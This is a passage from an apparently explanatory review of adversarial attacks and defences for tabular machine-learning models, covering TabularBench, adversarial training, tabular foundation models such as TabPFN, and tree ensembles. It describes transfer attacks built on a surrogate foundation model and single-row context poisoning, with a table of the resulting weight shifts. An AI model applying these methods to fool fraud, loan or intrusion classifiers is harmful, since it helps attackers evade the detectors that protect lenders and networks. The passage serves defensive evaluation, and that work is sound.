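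It also uses no adaptive attacks, which Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge, inviting others to contribute some. This omission matters less for adversarial training than for most defences, because adversarial training is not designed to hide gradients. However, an adversarially trained network can still end up with gradients that mislead the attack.

The budget of 0.5 probably excludes some easy changes, such as switching a loan from 36 to 60 months, because the paper's sample code scales numbers to between 0 and 1. Larger budgets can also undo a defence. At a budget of 5, adversarially trained TabNet fell to 0% on phishing, though the best version with synthetic rows stayed above 40%.

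The main text describes the loan data as having 28 columns and nine rules, all non-linear, while the appendix gives 47 columns and ten rules, three of them linear. One-hot coding may explain the extra columns but cannot explain the extra rule. Anyone reproducing the results should take the rules from the published code.

The same dataset contains only loans that Lending Club approved. The benchmark labels a loan as rejected if the borrower failed to repay it. A real lender's model also scores applicants who are refused loans, and the benchmark can't show how a model treats them. The appendix also describes a random split, so the results do not show how well the defences work on later loans.

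TabularBench's leaderboard ranks the models on each dataset by robust accuracy under the constrained attack. It lists precision and MCC further along the row, where a reader can spot the collapsed models. Simonetto and colleagues said they would update the leaderboard regularly, but the project seems to have grown little since 2024. In February 2026, its documentation still listed three attacks, five datasets and five architectures. In April 2026, the *tabularbench* package's page on the website of Socket, a software security company, showed a single release, version 0.1.0. For a company, the leaderboard is therefore better read as a record of the 2024 experiments than as the current state of the art.

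### Training on cheap attacks

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of attacked rows, and rows that obey all of a dataset's rules are slow to produce. Training would be faster if a model could learn to resist realistic attacks by practising on quick ones that ignore the rules.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* tested whether models can be protected against realistic attacks by hardening them with unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate. In text classification, botnet detection and malware classification, this worked only under specific conditions. Success in one of these domains therefore does not guarantee success in another, and is even weaker evidence for loans or invoices, which the study did not cover.

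The loan application suggests one reason the shortcut can fail. Suppose PGD fools the model by lowering the monthly instalment but not the loan amount. Training on such rows corrects the model's response to instalments that are too low for the loan. No real application has that flaw, because the lender's software computes the instalment. A borrower who asks for a smaller loan lowers both numbers together, and the training did not cover that change. If PGD had instead succeeded by raising the stated income, the training would have helped, because a real borrower can do the same.

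A company can find out which case applies by training three versions of its model: one without a defence, one on low-compute attacks and one on constrained attacks. It then sets all three to the same false alarm rate and runs the same constrained attack against each. If the second version does nearly as well as the third, low-compute attacks are good enough for later retraining.

There are few alternatives to adversarial training to compare. In their review of attack papers, Dyrmishi and colleagues found adversarial training or a variant in 18 studies, far more than any other defence. They identified only one defence designed specifically for tables, the extra computed columns of the 2021 framework, and the rest came from work on images.

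### Tabular foundation models

SAP bought Prior Labs, the maker of TabPFN, in 2026, a sign that companies intend to use tabular foundation models on their own data. There is still little evidence on the security of these models, and most of it concerns older versions.

In measurements so far, foundation models are as easy to fool as ordinary neural networks. On phishing data, robust accuracy under the CAA attack was 25.2% for TabPFNv2 and 20.2% for TabICL, while the five undefended networks in TabularBench ranged from 8.9% to 58.0%. These results come from separate studies and are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that pretraining on huge numbers of tables provides protection.

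An attacker can also use a foundation model to attack other models. Djilani and colleagues altered rows to fool foundation models, then tested them on other models. The rows also fooled random forests and XGBoost and, to a lesser extent, conventional neural networks. This makes the attack easier, because a foundation model needs no training, only some labelled rows as context. A bank that uses a tree ensemble should therefore include a public foundation model among the surrogates in its test.

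Djilani and colleagues propose two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights, much like ordinary adversarial training. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and changes the examples the model reads:

1. Start with a context of genuine labelled rows.
2. Attack some of those rows so that the model errs on them.
3. Put the altered rows into the context in place of the originals, with the correct labels.
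4. Repeat with the new context, so that the share of attacked rows grows.

This improved robustness on several of their benchmarks, and it is attractive for a company that uses a supplier's model and cannot retrain it. But it protects the model only while the altered rows are in the context. A system that picks the most similar past customers for each applicant may leave them out. Every altered row also takes the place of a genuine one. The company should measure false alarms again after the change.

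#### Attacks through the context

A single planted row can strongly influence a prediction. TabPFN's prediction behaves much like a weighted vote in which each context row counts towards its own label. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* measured how the weights shift when the context includes one poison row, a copy of the target with the wrong label. The table covers targets whose prediction flipped, and the weights add up to 1 apart from rounding.

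| Data | Weight on the wrong label before the attack | Poison row | Genuine rows with the wrong label | Rows with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.000 | 0.637 | 0.117 | 0.246 |
| California housing | 0.126 | 0.237 | 0.445 | 0.318 |
| Climate model | 0.114 | 0.370 | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| Codrna | 0.021 | 0.204 | 0.507 | 0.289 |
| Covertype | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.527 | 0.147 |

On the banknote data, the poison row has more weight than all the genuine rows combined. On the other four datasets it has less than 40% of the weight, and the flip depends on genuine rows with the wrong label gaining weight too, from 0.021 to 0.507 on Codrna. The poison row seems to change how the model weights neighbouring rows as well as adding its own weight. A defence that only limits the weight of any single row would not prevent this.

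These are the successful cases, so they show how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. For the banknote targets that the model still predicted correctly, the poison row had a weight of 0.288.

TabPFN was more accurate than XGBoost, a tree ensemble, in tests with manipulated data, but not clearly more robust. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* subjected both models to eight kinds of manipulation on 49 datasets and concludes that TabPFN dominates under every one, with a lead of between 0.014 and 0.046. But TabPFN already led by 0.026 on clean data, and manipulation reduced its score more than XGBoost's in five of the eight conditions and less in three. The harshest condition cut TabPFN from 0.854 to 0.756 and XGBoost from 0.828 to 0.737, which is nearly the same loss.

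*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* has a better design for a security team because its two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, cover network intrusion, a field where models face real attackers. It tests four attacks on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, using the same data splits and preprocessing for each model: flipped labels, backdoors, a biased choice of correctly labelled rows, and evasion through a surrogate model. The comparison still can't be exact, because a planted row affects XGBoost only after retraining. If the foundation model's context changes every day and XGBoost is retrained once a year, the foundation model would be more exposed even if both lost the same accuracy in the tests.

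### Are tree ensembles safer than neural networks?

The 2021 framework by Simonetto and colleagues provides the closest thing to a like-for-like test of neural networks and random forests. Its genetic search succeeded far more often against the neural networks, with success rates of 97.48% versus 41.5% on loan data. The search uses only the model's scores, so the networks' gradients gave it no advantage.

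The trees' apparent advantage may be mainly due to the search being poor at attacking forests. When Djilani and colleagues tested a random forest on rows made against VIME, its robust accuracy on loans fell to 6.5%, far lower than under a direct attack and about as low as that of most undefended networks in TabularBench. Meskini and colleagues likewise found that transferred rows hurt CatBoost more than they hurt a neural network.

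Other studies cannot settle the question. TabAttackBench did not include tree models. Kireev and colleagues attacked XGBoost, TabNet and logistic regression, but the success rates given earlier are averages over all three.

A fair comparison would use the same rows, rules, budget and false alarm rate for both models. It would test each model against the best attacks available for its type, including a leaf search and an exact solver for trees, and against rows crafted to fool the other model. None of these studies does all of that. Until one does, a company has no good reason to choose a tree ensemble for its security alone. Trees do have one practical advantage, because a solver can sometimes prove that no attack within the budget exists.
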